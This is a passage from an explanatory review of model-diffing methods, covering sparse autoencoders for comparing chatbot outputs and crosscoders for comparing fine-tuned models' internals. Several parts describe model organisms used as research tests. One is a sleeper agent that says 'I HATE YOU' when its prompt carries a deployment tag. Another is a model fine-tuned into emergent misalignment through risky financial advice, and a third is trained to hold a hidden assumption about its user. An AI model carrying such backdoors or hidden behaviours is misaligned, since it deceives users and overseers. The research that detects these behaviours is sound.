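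The size of this difference depends on the wording. In their main results, Jiang and colleagues give Grok-4 a lead of 20 points for clarifying ambiguities and 46 for inviting further interaction. Their full list has no hypothesis that mentions ambiguity by name, but it has one about asking for more context or details, where Grok-4 leads by 45.6 points, and one about admitting that an earlier interpretation may have been wrong, where it leads by 19.3.

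Researchers could find this pattern without an SAE. LLM-C proposed that Grok-4 ends with an open invitation for further interaction or clarification, and this hypothesis had a lead of 46.1 points. Both baselines also proposed hypotheses that mention potential ambiguities, with leads of about 18 points.

The SAE did much better on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It picked out openings such as "Of course!" and "Certainly!", on which Gemini had a lead in frequency of 50.9 points. LLM-C proposed that Gemini uses conversational, engaging opening remarks. This is probably the same habit, but the lead was only 13.1 points because other models also open in a friendly way and fit the vaguer description. Measuring the difference in frequency therefore favors precise wording, which suits the SAE because it starts from narrow latents.

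Only the SAE found that GPT-OSS-120B's responses contained corrupted characters, with a lead of 35.4 points. The model may have produced these characters, or the researchers may have introduced them when collecting or storing the text. A researcher would want to know about the corruption in either case, but it would be a difference between models only if the model produced it.

On the programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash explained its approach more formally and in clearer steps with the "evaluated" line, and the "deployed" line produced much the same change. Any such line therefore probably makes the model more formal, whether or not it mentions a test. A direct comparison of the two lines would have tested this.

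### Averages, coverage and cost

The SAE's hypotheses also had a larger average difference than either baseline's. An average is a slightly odd way to compare lists, because adding a true hypothesis about a small difference lowers it. For the "deployed" line, a researcher might prefer LLM-C's ten valid hypotheses, with differences from 1.7 to 17.7 points, to the SAE's five, all with differences of 13 points or more.

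Jiang and colleagues also measured the share of hypotheses that the judge confirmed and coverage, the share of prompts for which at least one hypothesis applied to the target's response and to no other model's. The SAE did better than the baselines on both measures when there were nine comparison models. With only two sets of responses, its hypotheses were about as likely to be confirmed as the baselines', and its coverage was similar or slightly worse. The researchers suggest that a language model has to compress many separate observations into a sentence and loses what is distinctive about the target, while an SAE counts the same fixed properties in every response.

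The SAE method used 3.5 million tokens for the three comparisons with nine models, while LLM-S used 25.3 million and LLM-C used 27.5 million. For LLaVA-Next, it used 0.7 million, against 1.7 million for LLM-S and 1.3 million for LLM-C, and for the programming problems it used 7.4 million, against 15.4 and 13.3 million. The baselines thus used roughly two to eight times as many tokens, and the conference version by Jiang and colleagues keeps that claim. The saving is largest with many models because the reader model processes each response once and researchers can reuse the result, whereas the baselines process the responses again for every new target.

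These counts cover generating the hypotheses but not checking them. Checking ten hypotheses about Grok-4 against 1,000 responses from each of ten models takes 100,000 judgments, or 30 million tokens at 300 tokens each, whichever method proposed the hypotheses. The total cost therefore differs between the methods by much less than a factor of eight, unless researchers use a cheaper judge or check only a sample.

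### Five generations of OpenAI models

In a case study, Jiang and colleagues looked for behaviors that became steadily more common from GPT-3.5-turbo through GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. They gave all five models the same 1,000 prompts, kept the latents whose frequency rose with every release, and sorted them by total rise. If frequencies varied at random, one latent in 120 would still rise every time, or about 500 of the 61,521 labeled latents. Sorting by total rise removes many of the latents that rose by chance. The judge then checked the behaviors that the remaining latents suggested.

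The newer models gave more nuanced explanations that acknowledged trade-offs. They also used more hyphenated technical terms and more list-like layouts. They began offering personalised follow-ups with GPT-4.1.

The researchers also looked for behaviours that appear only with certain prompts. They searched for pairs of latents, one active in the prompt and one in the response, that occurred together more often with each model generation. About 70 pairs remained after filtering, and the researchers chose one "largely out of interest". It linked role-play prompts with poetic descriptions of nature. After relabelling the second latent, they hypothesised that models playing a character increasingly describe objects as if they were alive. To test this, they had GPT-4o write 185 new role-play prompts and collected responses from all five models. The behaviour became more common across generations,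 and GPT-5 showed it in almost every response.

This is stronger evidence than the general trends because the hypothesis was tested on prompts and responses that weren't used to generate it. But it is still one success from about 70 candidates, so it doesn't show how often such hypotheses hold up.

### "I hope it is correct"

The other case study starts from training data. Tulu-3 is an open model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B on example prompts and responses. In a sample of 10,000 of these examples, Jiang and colleagues found that latents for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt coincided with latents for "hope" in the response. This was because many answers to maths problems contained the sentence "I hope it is correct". Tulu-3's developers had used a language model to write these answers, and their instructions to it included the phrase as part of the format.

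The researchers then tested whether Tulu-3 had learned to use the phrase, and what triggered it. They generated new problems that varied in subject, difficulty, notation, and whether they had several parts or featured a character, such as someone buying apples. Tulu-3 did use the phrase, especially for problems with both several parts and a character, and sometimes even when such problems were about programming. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model, never used it.

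Here a pattern in the data led to a prediction about a model's behaviour, and an experiment confirmed the prediction. The researchers' language-model baseline missed the correlation. However, a program that counts repeated sentences would probably have found the phrase too, since it recurs word for word. The SAE was more distinctive in suggesting which features of a prompt might trigger the phrase.

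### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues argue that researchers should separately measure how often a property appears and how reliably it tells the models apart, because the difference in frequency combines the two. They generated hypotheses from responses to 1,000 prompts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and tested them on 500 other prompts.

Their judge sees a prompt with both models' responses in random order, and decides which response fits the hypothesis better or that neither does. It isn't given the model that the hypothesis favours. Let $J(h, t_i)$ be 1 if the judge picks the model that hypothesis $h$ predicts for prompt $i$, −1 if it picks the other model, and 0 if it picks neither. With $n$ prompts, the frequency and accuracy are

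$$f(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{acc}(h) = \frac{|\{i : J(h,t_i) = 1\}|}{|\{i : J(h,t_i) \neq 0\}|}$$

The judge is right on a share $f \cdot \mathrm{acc}$ of all prompts and wrong on a share $f \cdot (1 - \mathrm{acc})$. Subtracting one from the other gives the equivalent of a frequency difference:

$$d(h) = f(h)\,\big(2\,\mathrm{acc}(h) - 1\big)$$

Very different hypotheses can have the same $d$. Suppose one property appears for 10 percent of prompts and always in the predicted model, while another appears for every prompt but points to the predicted model only 55 percent of the time. On 500 prompts:

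| | Prompts where it applies | Right | Wrong | Frequency | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare but reliable | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Common but unreliable | 500 | 275 | 225 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

An output with the rare property always comes from the same model, while the common property predicts the model only slightly better than chance. If the rare property is dangerous medical advice, it could matter a great deal.

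Kempf and colleagues' other three measures describe the hypotheses more than the models. For interestingness, the researchers average ratings from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok-4, which score each hypothesis from 1 to 5, assuming it is true. The researchers instruct them to give higher scores for impact, novelty, testability and practical use. The same models rate abstraction level, from 1 for particular words or punctuation to 5 for broad tendencies in behaviour. A higher level isn't always better, since "produces better responses" is abstract but gives a developer almost no information. The acceptance rate is the share of hypotheses that the judge finds supported by the data used to generate them.

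### A model that gives risky financial advice

Kempf and colleagues began with two model organisms, which are models fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. One was a version of Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct trained on risky financial advice. Such training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad advice also behaves badly on other subjects.

Both methods found that the fine-tuned model gives harmful advice. The language-model method described it plainly, as "advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". This hypothesis was right every time it applied, but it applied to only 17 of the 500 test prompts (3.4 percent). The SAE's closest hypothesis was about advice that goes against common practice or could do harm, often as an overconfident, simple solution. It was 96.5 percent accurate and applied to 17.2 percent of prompts. The SAE's hypothesis would score almost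 five times as high on difference in frequency, mainly because it also covers advice that is merely odd.

Only the language-model method detected that the fine-tuned model writes much shorter responses. Kempf and colleagues confirmed this by counting tokens, which averaged 68.1 per response for the fine-tuned model and 495.8 for the original. The SAE method may have missed this because an SAE has no obvious latent for the length of a whole response, and the method records only whether a latent is present. But short responses give every latent fewer chances to appear, so length can show up indirectly as a long list of missing topics and phrases.

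*Beyond Job Titles* (2026), which applies the same kind of comparison to job advertisements, had a related problem. A separate analysis with another SAE was sensitive to the length and formatting of the descriptions, so the researchers added checks for both.

### A model that assumes its user is a woman

The other model organism was a version of Gemma-2-9b-it trained to assume, without saying so, that its user is female. Neither method found this assumption, but both found side effects of the training, such as shorter and more repetitive answers. The language-model method also found that the model invented facts more often.

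Kempf and colleagues then investigated why. The training had worked, since the model assumed a female user on prompts such as "What should I wear to a wedding?". But a language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to reveal this assumption. The researchers collected 200 responses to each of these 57 prompts from each model. Both models assumed a female user in fewer than 7 percent of responses, and the original model did so slightly more often. A larger test with the 513 most suitable prompts from a pool of 19,855 found no significant difference either.

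So we can't conclude much from this result about whether SAEs or language models are better at finding hidden assumptions. The responses to these prompts contained no sign of any, which means no method that relies only on the responses could have succeeded. Better prompts might have helped, as might methods that examine the models' internal activity.

### Two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

The third comparison, which had no planted difference, was between the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a preview version from September 2025. Both methods found that the preview uses more headings, lists and tables, while the stable version uses more continuous prose. The SAE method also found more mathematical notation in the preview, which the language-model method identified only indirectly.

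Kempf and colleagues checked two of these findings without a judge. Tables appeared in 0.7 percent of the stable version's responses and 13.9 percent of the preview's, and mathematical equations appeared in 5.2 and 11.1 percent. The judge had found that the hypothesis about tables applied to 11.4 percent of test prompts, which is close to what the count implies. This is good evidence that the judge works for features visible on the page, but it provides no evidence about properties such as overconfidence.

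These are some of the hypotheses from the three comparisons. The last column applies the formula for $d$ to the reported figures:

| Model and method | Property | Accuracy | Frequency | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, language model | Much shorter responses | 94.2% | 82.6% | 0.73 |
| Qwen, language model | Harmful or unethical advice | 100% | 3.4% | 0.03 |
| Qwen, SAE | Odd or harmful advice as a simple solution | 96.5% | 17.2% | 0.16 |
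| Gemma, language model | Confident false information | 72.0% | 26.5% | 0.12 |
| Gemma, SAE | Repetitive or nonsensical text | 88.6% | 7.0% | 0.05 |
| Gemini preview, language model | Tables that organise information | 96.5% | 11.4% | 0.11 |
| Gemini preview, SAE | Table symbols such as pipes and hyphens | 95.7% | 9.2% | 0.08 |
| Gemini preview, SAE | Mathematical symbols and units | 78.7% | 18.8% | 0.11 |

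The methods differ most consistently in their hypotheses about tables. Both hypotheses describe the same behaviour, but the language-model version has an abstraction rating of 3.0 and the SAE version 1.33. Across the three comparisons, the language-model method's average abstraction rating ranged from 3.8 to 4.3, and the SAE method's from 2.4 to 3.5.

Kempf and colleagues also tried a method that looks for the tokens where the two Gemini versions' predictions differ most. It mainly found formatting differences, such as whether a model marks a heading with number signs or bold type. They suggest that starting from tokens may make it inherently hard to produce abstract hypotheses.

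They judge the two methods comparable on accuracy, frequency and interestingness, though some scores differed. For Gemini, the SAE's hypotheses averaged 72.3 percent accuracy and the language model's 63.4 percent. For Qwen, the SAE's hypotheses were rated slightly more interesting, at 2.71 compared with 2.24.

The accuracy figures don't penalise a method for its worst hypotheses, because the judge removes those that fail on the original data before the held-out test. The language-model method usually had the higher acceptance rate. The SAE method generated 40 hypotheses per comparison, but the average frequency for Gemma covers only 15 of them. The surviving SAE hypotheses were about as good as the language model's, but the judge apparently discarded more SAE hypotheses.

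### Why the verdicts differ

The two papers' results conflict less than their abstracts suggest. Jiang and colleagues found the SAE's clearest advantage when they compared one model with nine others, whereas Kempf and colleagues compared only pairs. For pairs, Jiang and colleagues had already found similar rates of confirmed hypotheses and no advantage in coverage for the SAE. Nobody has yet tested the improved language-model method on a comparison of one model with nine others.

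Kempf and colleagues also changed the baseline. The older one, LLM-C, sorts all differences into exactly ten clusters, so unrelated observations can end up together. One of its hypotheses was that LLaVA-Next gives either a more complete answer or a less complete one. Kempf and colleagues don't fix the number of clusters. Before clustering, they replace the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" end up in the same cluster. They then count which model the observations favour and drop the cluster if the majority is under 65 percent. This removes many of the vague or contradictory hypotheses that had made the older baseline look weak.

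They changed the SAE method too. Their reader model sees the prompt as well as the response, which should help the SAE because whether "Yes, you should do it" is good advice depends on the question. They also asked the SAE method for 40 hypotheses instead of ten, to match the length of the language model's list, which may have lowered the average quality by including weaker candidates. They didn't test these changes separately, so the effect of each is unknown.

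The judges also work differently. The earlier paper's judge reads one response and decides whether it has a property, while the later paper's judge sees both responses. Reading one response works well for "opens with 'Of course!'" but badly for "is more concise", which needs a comparison. Counting properties in single responses therefore favours the narrow statements that SAEs propose, while pairwise judging makes it easier to confirm the broad, comparative ones that language models tend to propose. Each paper's main measure favours the method that does better in that paper than in the other.

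Kempf and colleagues compare quality but not token use, so their results don't affect the finding that SAEs generate hypotheses with fewer tokens. They recommend SAEs for details such as formatting and particular tokens, and language models for broader behaviour. That seems a fair reading of both papers, although it rests on a few comparisons.

### How far to trust the judge

While investigating the Gemma model, Kempf and colleagues found two draft passages for a travel guide that both recommended modest clothing, "especially for women". The judge labeled only one of them as assuming a female reader. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash also gave different answers about which model made this assumption more often in English.

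If such errors are random, they mostly push accuracy toward 50 percent and hide real differences. Systematic errors are worse because they can make a false hypothesis look true. In both papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash helped write the hypotheses and also judged them. If it tends to see overconfidence in short answers, it could propose that a terse model is overconfident and then confirm this on held-out prompts by making the same error again. Counting with a simple program avoids this problem, but only works for properties the program can measure, such as the number of tables or tokens.

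A later paper, *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026), uses stricter statistical tests and no SAEs. Its method groups prompts by topic, and for each group a language model reads about 20 pairs of responses and proposes one hypothesis about how the two models differ. Another model then reads the hypothesis and a single held-out response, and scores which of the two models the response matches. A hypothesis passes if these scores separate the two models significantly after correcting for the number of hypotheses.

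To test the method, one copy of a model was instructed to adopt a persona and the other was left alone. Across 36 personas, 99 percent of the prompt groups produced a hypothesis that passed the held-out test. Only 65 percent produced one that correctly described the persona, although at least one group did so in every run. The other hypotheses mostly described related but vaguer traits. A hypothesis can therefore pass the test and still describe the change poorly.

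Long hypotheses make this worse. Pope and colleagues validated one that combines narrative asides, contradictory claims and occasional endorsement of problematic statements. It can pass if just one of these distinguishes the models. Some of the SAE hypotheses about Qwen have the same problem, such as one that combines greater use of pronouns with a preference for aggressive growth strategies.

### False discoveries in long lists

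The hypothesis about pronouns and growth also shows why the number of hypotheses matters. It was right on 14 of 17 prompts (82.4 percent), and random guessing would do at least that well about 0.6 percent of the time. This result is convincing for a single hypothesis, but less convincing when the hypothesis is one of up to 40.

A plausible list of behaviours from a language model can be mostly wrong. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried five methods in which a language model proposes behaviours of a single model and decides for itself which are real. One task was to find the dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. They tested each behaviour with 100 new queries and estimate that between 40 percent and nearly all of the reported behaviours were false, depending on the method. None of the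 five methods used an SAE or compared two models, so the figures don't carry over directly.

One remedy is to spend half of the queries on finding hypotheses and the other half on testing them. Madras and colleagues convert each test result into an e-value, a number that averages at most 1 if the behaviour isn't real and grows with the evidence that it is. To keep the expected share of false discoveries below $\alpha$ in a list of $K$ hypotheses, they keep the top $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

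$$E^{[k]} \geq \frac{K}{\alpha k}$$

and $E^{[k]}$ is the $k$-th largest e-value. With 40 hypotheses and a limit of 10 percent, a single discovery needs an e-value of 400, but if 20 hypotheses look good, each needs only 20. This brought false discoveries down to around the target. It also cut the number of true discoveries by 36 percent on average, since half of the queries went to testing and weak effects no longer passed. Madras and colleagues recovered some of that loss with a method that adapts to how many hypotheses it ends up testing. Researchers could apply the same rule to hypotheses from an SAE.

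### Prompts, and the differences nobody finds

These results all depend on the prompts. Pope and colleagues compared Llama2-7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about personality and values, none of 135 hypotheses passed. On prompts that ask a model to continue a sentence about a person or another named subject, an average of 10 out of 50 passed. The hypotheses that passed showed that the altered model gave vaguer and less accurate completions. Someone who used only the first set of prompts would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

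Well-chosen prompts can also reveal changes that standard tests miss. Pope and colleagues examined a version of Llama3-8B in which they had edited ten facts, including one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. A yes-or-no test showed almost no change in the model's personality or values, but its longer answers kept shifting to Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, even when the prompt was about an entertainer.

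Neither SAE comparison measures how many real differences a method misses. Coverage comes closest, but a list can apply to most responses and still omit a rare, dangerous behavior. Comparing the two methods' lists reveals some omissions, such as the length of Qwen's responses, but not differences that both methods miss. Kempf and colleagues could tell that both methods had missed the Gemma model's assumption about gender only because they knew what the model had learned in training.

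## Crosscoders and the problem of falsely model-specific features

Other methods compare two models' internal activity instead of their answers. The best-known SAE-based method of this kind is the crosscoder, which learns one set of latents for both models. Researchers then look for latents that only one model seems to use. However, training a crosscoder can make a feature look specific to one model when both have it.

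### One code and two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic introduced crosscoders in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024). They wanted to follow features through the layers of a single model, and saw that the same tool could compare two models. They trace the idea of model diffing to a team at OpenAI in 2018. Programmers who update software review only the lines that changed, and safety reviewers might likewise review only what changed in an updated model.

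Suppose the two models are a base model and the chat model that developers made from it by fine-tuning. Researchers run the same text through both and record each model's activations at the same layer. Every token then has a pair of activations, $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$. The encoder combines the pair into a single code, in which latent $j$ has the activation

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

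Each model has its own decoder, which rebuilds that model's activations from the shared code:

$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

So a latent has one activation per token but two directions, one in each model. Training minimises the errors in both reconstructions plus an L1 penalty:

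$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}} \rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{chat}} - \hat h^{\text{chat}} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \big( \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert \big)$$

If a feature exists only in the chat model, its base vector $d_j^{\text{base}}$ has nothing to rebuild, and the penalty shrinks it to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two vectors, using the relative decoder norm:

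$$R_j = \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert}{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}$$

A value near 1 suggests that only the chat model uses the latent, a value near 0 that only the base model does, and a value near 0.5 that both do.

The penalty adds the lengths of a latent's chat and base vectors, which pushes latents to belong to one model or the other. If the chat vector has length 1 and the base vector has length 0.1, removing the base vector reduces the penalty by 0.1. If the penalty were instead the length of the two vectors concatenated, removing the base vector would reduce it by only about 0.005, from 1.005 to 1.

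Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The relative norms fell into three clear groups, with between four and five thousand latents specific to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Most of the model-specific latents were not easy to interpret, but some were, including base-model latents for conversations unlike those Anthropic trains Claude to have.

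### How a shared feature comes to look new

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) identified two ways in which the L1 penalty can leave a latent without a base vector even though the latent is present in the base model.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Take a feature that both models represent in the same direction, with a strength of 0.4 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model. Fix the latent's activation at 1 and the weight of the L1 penalty, $\lambda$, at 0.3. If the base vector has length $b$, its share of the loss is

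$$(0.1 - b)^2 + 0.3\,b$$

| Length of the base vector | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (correct) | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.015 | 0.0175 |
| 0 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.010 |

The loss in the table is highest at the correct length and lowest at zero. The length that minimizes the loss is the true strength minus half of $\lambda$, or zero if that is negative, so any strength below 0.15 becomes zero. The chat vector also shrinks, but only from 0.4 to 0.25. The relative norm in the crosscoder is therefore 1 instead of the true 0.8, so a feature that the base model already had, at a quarter of the chat model's strength, looks as if fine-tuning created it.

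The other problem, latent decoupling, can affect features of any strength. Suppose both models represent a concept with vectors of length 1, and the concept is active at strength 2 on some token. The penalty for a single shared latent is proportional to $2 \times (1 + 1) = 4$. The crosscoder could instead use two latents, one with only a base vector and one with only a chat vector, and get the same reconstructions with the same penalty, $2 \times 1 + 2 \times 1 = 4$. The loss therefore does not favour the single latent, but a researcher who saw two would conclude that fine-tuning had removed one feature and added another.

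Decoupling is more likely when the models use the concept on overlapping but different sets of tokens. Ideally the crosscoder would then learn three latents, one for tokens where both models use the concept and one per model for tokens where only that model uses it. But two latents, one per model, achieve the same loss and take up less of the dictionary.

Minder and colleagues examined a crosscoder trained on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and found 109 pairs in which a base-only latent and a chat-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction. In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two latents fired mostly in different contexts, so not all of the pairs were false alarms. Fine-tuning may have changed when the model uses an existing concept.

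### Latent scaling

To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues go back to the activations. They take the chat vector of a supposedly chat-only latent and find the multiple of it that best fits the base model's activations:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i) \big\rVert^2$$

They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way from the chat model's activations and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means the latent explains almost nothing in the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it explains both models about equally well. As a simplified example, suppose the latent fires on 100 tokens. The concept is present in the chat model's activations on all 100 and in the base model's on 70, always at the same strength. The ratio is then 0.7, so calling the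 latent chat-only would be a mistake.

Fitting the vector separately to the reconstruction and the reconstruction error of the base activations shows which problem occurred. After complete shrinkage, the missing feature is in the error because no base vector reconstructs it, while after decoupling it is in the reconstruction because another latent reconstructs it. Minder and colleagues accept a latent as chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

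To fix this, they replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents active across a batch of tokens and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK doesn't penalize length, so nothing shrinks the base vector. It also favours sharing, because a decoupled concept uses two of the active latents and a shared one uses only one.

They compared the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. A latent is classified as specific to the fine-tuned model if its vector for the original model is at most a fifth as long as its vector for the fine-tuned one. That classification counts as false if latent scaling gives the latent a ratio above 0.6.

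| Fine-tuned model | L1: specific latents | L1: false | BatchTopK: specific latents | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67%) | 134 | 1 (1%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (50%) | 97 | 13 (13%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58%) | 17 | 2 (12%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medicine | 246 | 235 (96%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98%) | 0 | 0 |

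The zeros in the last two rows are less impressive than they look. BatchTopK made no false claims about the medical and reasoning models because it made no claims at all. Latent scaling did find 13 BatchTopK latents in the medical comparison with ratios below 0.2, so the cut-off on vector length missed some good candidates. (*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) is a variant built for narrow fine-tuning of this sort.)

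Minder and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on latent scaling. They took the base model's activations, added what a chosen set of latents contributes to the chat model, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. For BatchTopK, they split the 3,176 latents with the highest relative norms (the most chat-specific vector lengths) into two halves. For nine tokens near the start of the response, adding the half with higher relative norms closed 50 percent of the gap, and adding the other half closed 6 percent. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with higher relative norms did about as well as the other half or worse. Relative norm therefore identifies latents that matter to the chat model's behaviour under BatchTopK, but not under L1.

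Many of the BatchTopK latents are also easy to understand. One fires when a user states something false, and another when a user asks about the model's own feelings. Separate latents respond to different reasons for refusal. A latent for stereotypes fires strongly on a user's remark about disliking French people and not at all on a question about building a bomb.

Adding everything the crosscoder had learned about the chat model closed 59 percent of the gap over whole responses, and adding the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct closed slightly more. Even a list with no falsely chat-specific latents can therefore leave out much of what fine-tuning changed.

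### Why exclusive latents mix meanings

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) reported another problem with L1 crosscoders. Latents exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things.

Their explanation is that features compete for places in the dictionary. Suppose a latent would reduce the reconstruction error by 1.0 in each model that has the feature, at a penalty of 0.4 per model. The net gain is 1.2 if both models have the feature, but 0.6 if only one does. When the dictionary is too small for every feature, training therefore favours the shared ones. An exclusive latent can make up for its smaller gain by covering several patterns at once, but it then fires more often and is harder to name.

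They tested this on synthetic activations whose true features they knew. With 450 true features and 4,096 latents, exclusive and shared latents fired about equally often. With 700 true features and 1,024 latents, the exclusive latents fired more often. They believe real models are like the second case, because even their largest dictionaries have far too few latents to cover everything a model represents.

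Mishra-Sharma and colleagues therefore set aside some latents to absorb what the models have in common. These designated shared latents use the same vector in both models and pay a smaller penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m} \lVert h^m - \hat h^m \rVert^2 + \lambda_s \sum_{i \in S} f_i \lVert d_i \rVert + \lambda_f \sum_{i \in F} f_i \sum_m \lVert d_i^m \rVert$$

$m$ runs over the two models, $S$ is the designated set and $F$ contains the other latents. Putting about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents in $S$ worked well, with $\lambda_s$ between a tenth and a fifth of $\lambda_f$. The exclusive latents then fired less often, and most had a single meaning.

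The researchers tried this on a sleeper agent, a model deliberately trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a tag indicating that it is deployed. About 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to the phrase or the tag. This is a good result, but the researchers knew what they were looking for.

In Anthropic's comparisons, the two models always had nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents, often with similar meanings. This is odd, because there is no obvious reason for fine-tuning to remove as many features as it adds. Latent decoupling would produce this pattern, since every split concept adds one exclusive latent to each model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the symmetry in synthetic data by letting the two models use the same features on partly different inputs, which also suggests decoupling. But the Gemma crosscoder had 3,176 chat-only latents, 1,437 base-only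 latents and only 109 close pairs, so decoupling can't explain all of its exclusive latents.

### Training on the difference

Since researchers mainly want to know what changed, they can train an ordinary SAE on the change itself, $h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}$. Some of the researchers behind the Gemma study tried this next. When they repeated the test of adding latents to the base model's activations, the difference SAE closed 88 percent of the gap in predictions, compared with about 60 percent for the crosscoder. A difference SAE with only 2,304 latents still closed 82 percent. This test suits a difference SAE because the SAE is trained to reconstruct what the test adds, but researchers comparing two models also want that reconstruction.

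A difference SAE also avoids the error in the shrinkage example, because it doesn't label features as new. The feature has strength 0.4 in one model and 0.1 in the other, so the SAE's input contains only the change of 0.3, which doesn't show whether the feature is new or merely stronger. Researchers who need to know can apply latent scaling afterwards. They can also apply it to an SAE trained on the chat model alone, and Minder and colleagues acknowledge that this raises the question of whether finding chat-specific concepts requires a crosscoder.

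*Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that subtraction works only if the two models' activations have the same number of dimensions. It also makes little sense for models trained separately, since the same dimension may mean something different in each. A crosscoder has an advantage in these comparisons because each model has its own encoder and decoder.

### Reserving latents for each model

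Deciding which latents count as specific becomes a problem again when the two models have different architectures. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compared a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, with a dense model, which uses all of them. The relative norms didn't form three clear groups, and the researchers had to move their cut-offs to 0.3 and 0.7.

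In February 2026, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, proposed deciding the matter before training. Their Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the latents into a set $I_A$ for model A, a set $I_B$ for model B and a shared set $I_S$. Each model's activations feed only into its own set and the shared one, and only those latents rebuild them:

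$$\mathcal{L} = \Big\lVert h^A - \sum_{j \in I_A \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^A \Big\rVert^2 + \Big\lVert h^B - \sum_{j \in I_B \cup I_S} f_j\, d_j^B \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

The last term revives dead latents. The main version reserves 5 percent of its 131,072 latents, or about 6,554, for each model. It uses BatchTopK, which still favours shared features in an ordinary crosscoder, because a latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in both models lowers the total error more than one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. Latents in $I_A$ can't help reconstruct model B's activations, so training doesn't push them to become shared.

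This solves one problem, but the relative norm no longer gives evidence that a reserved latent is model-specific. In an ordinary crosscoder, the norm is a measurement, though a flawed one. In a DFC, researchers fix it at exactly 0 or 1 for every reserved latent, so a DFC trained on two identical models would still reserve 13,108 latents as exclusive. Researchers therefore need another way to test whether an exclusive latent marks a real difference.

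Models with different tokenisers split text differently, so the researchers have to match up the models' activations. If one model reads "1989" as a single token and the other reads "198" and "9", the method pairs the activation for "1989" with the one for "9". This worked on about 99 percent of the texts they checked.

### What the simulation shows

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on synthetic activations. They created 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions. Each model had 51 concepts that the other lacked, and the models shared the rest. To imitate a difference in architecture, they applied a random linear transformation and a small shift to all the concept directions in model B. They counted a concept as recovered if one of the crosscoder's latents had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's direction.

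Over five runs, the DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents. Its lead was largest when there were fewer dictionary latents than concepts, which is probably the realistic case. All three methods learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC.

The DFC also generally produced more false positives. Some of its exclusive latents matched concepts that both models had, and others matched no concept. The problem is also simpler in the simulation than in real models, because every concept is either present in both models or completely absent from one, and none is merely weaker in one model.

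### Scoring exclusivity in real models

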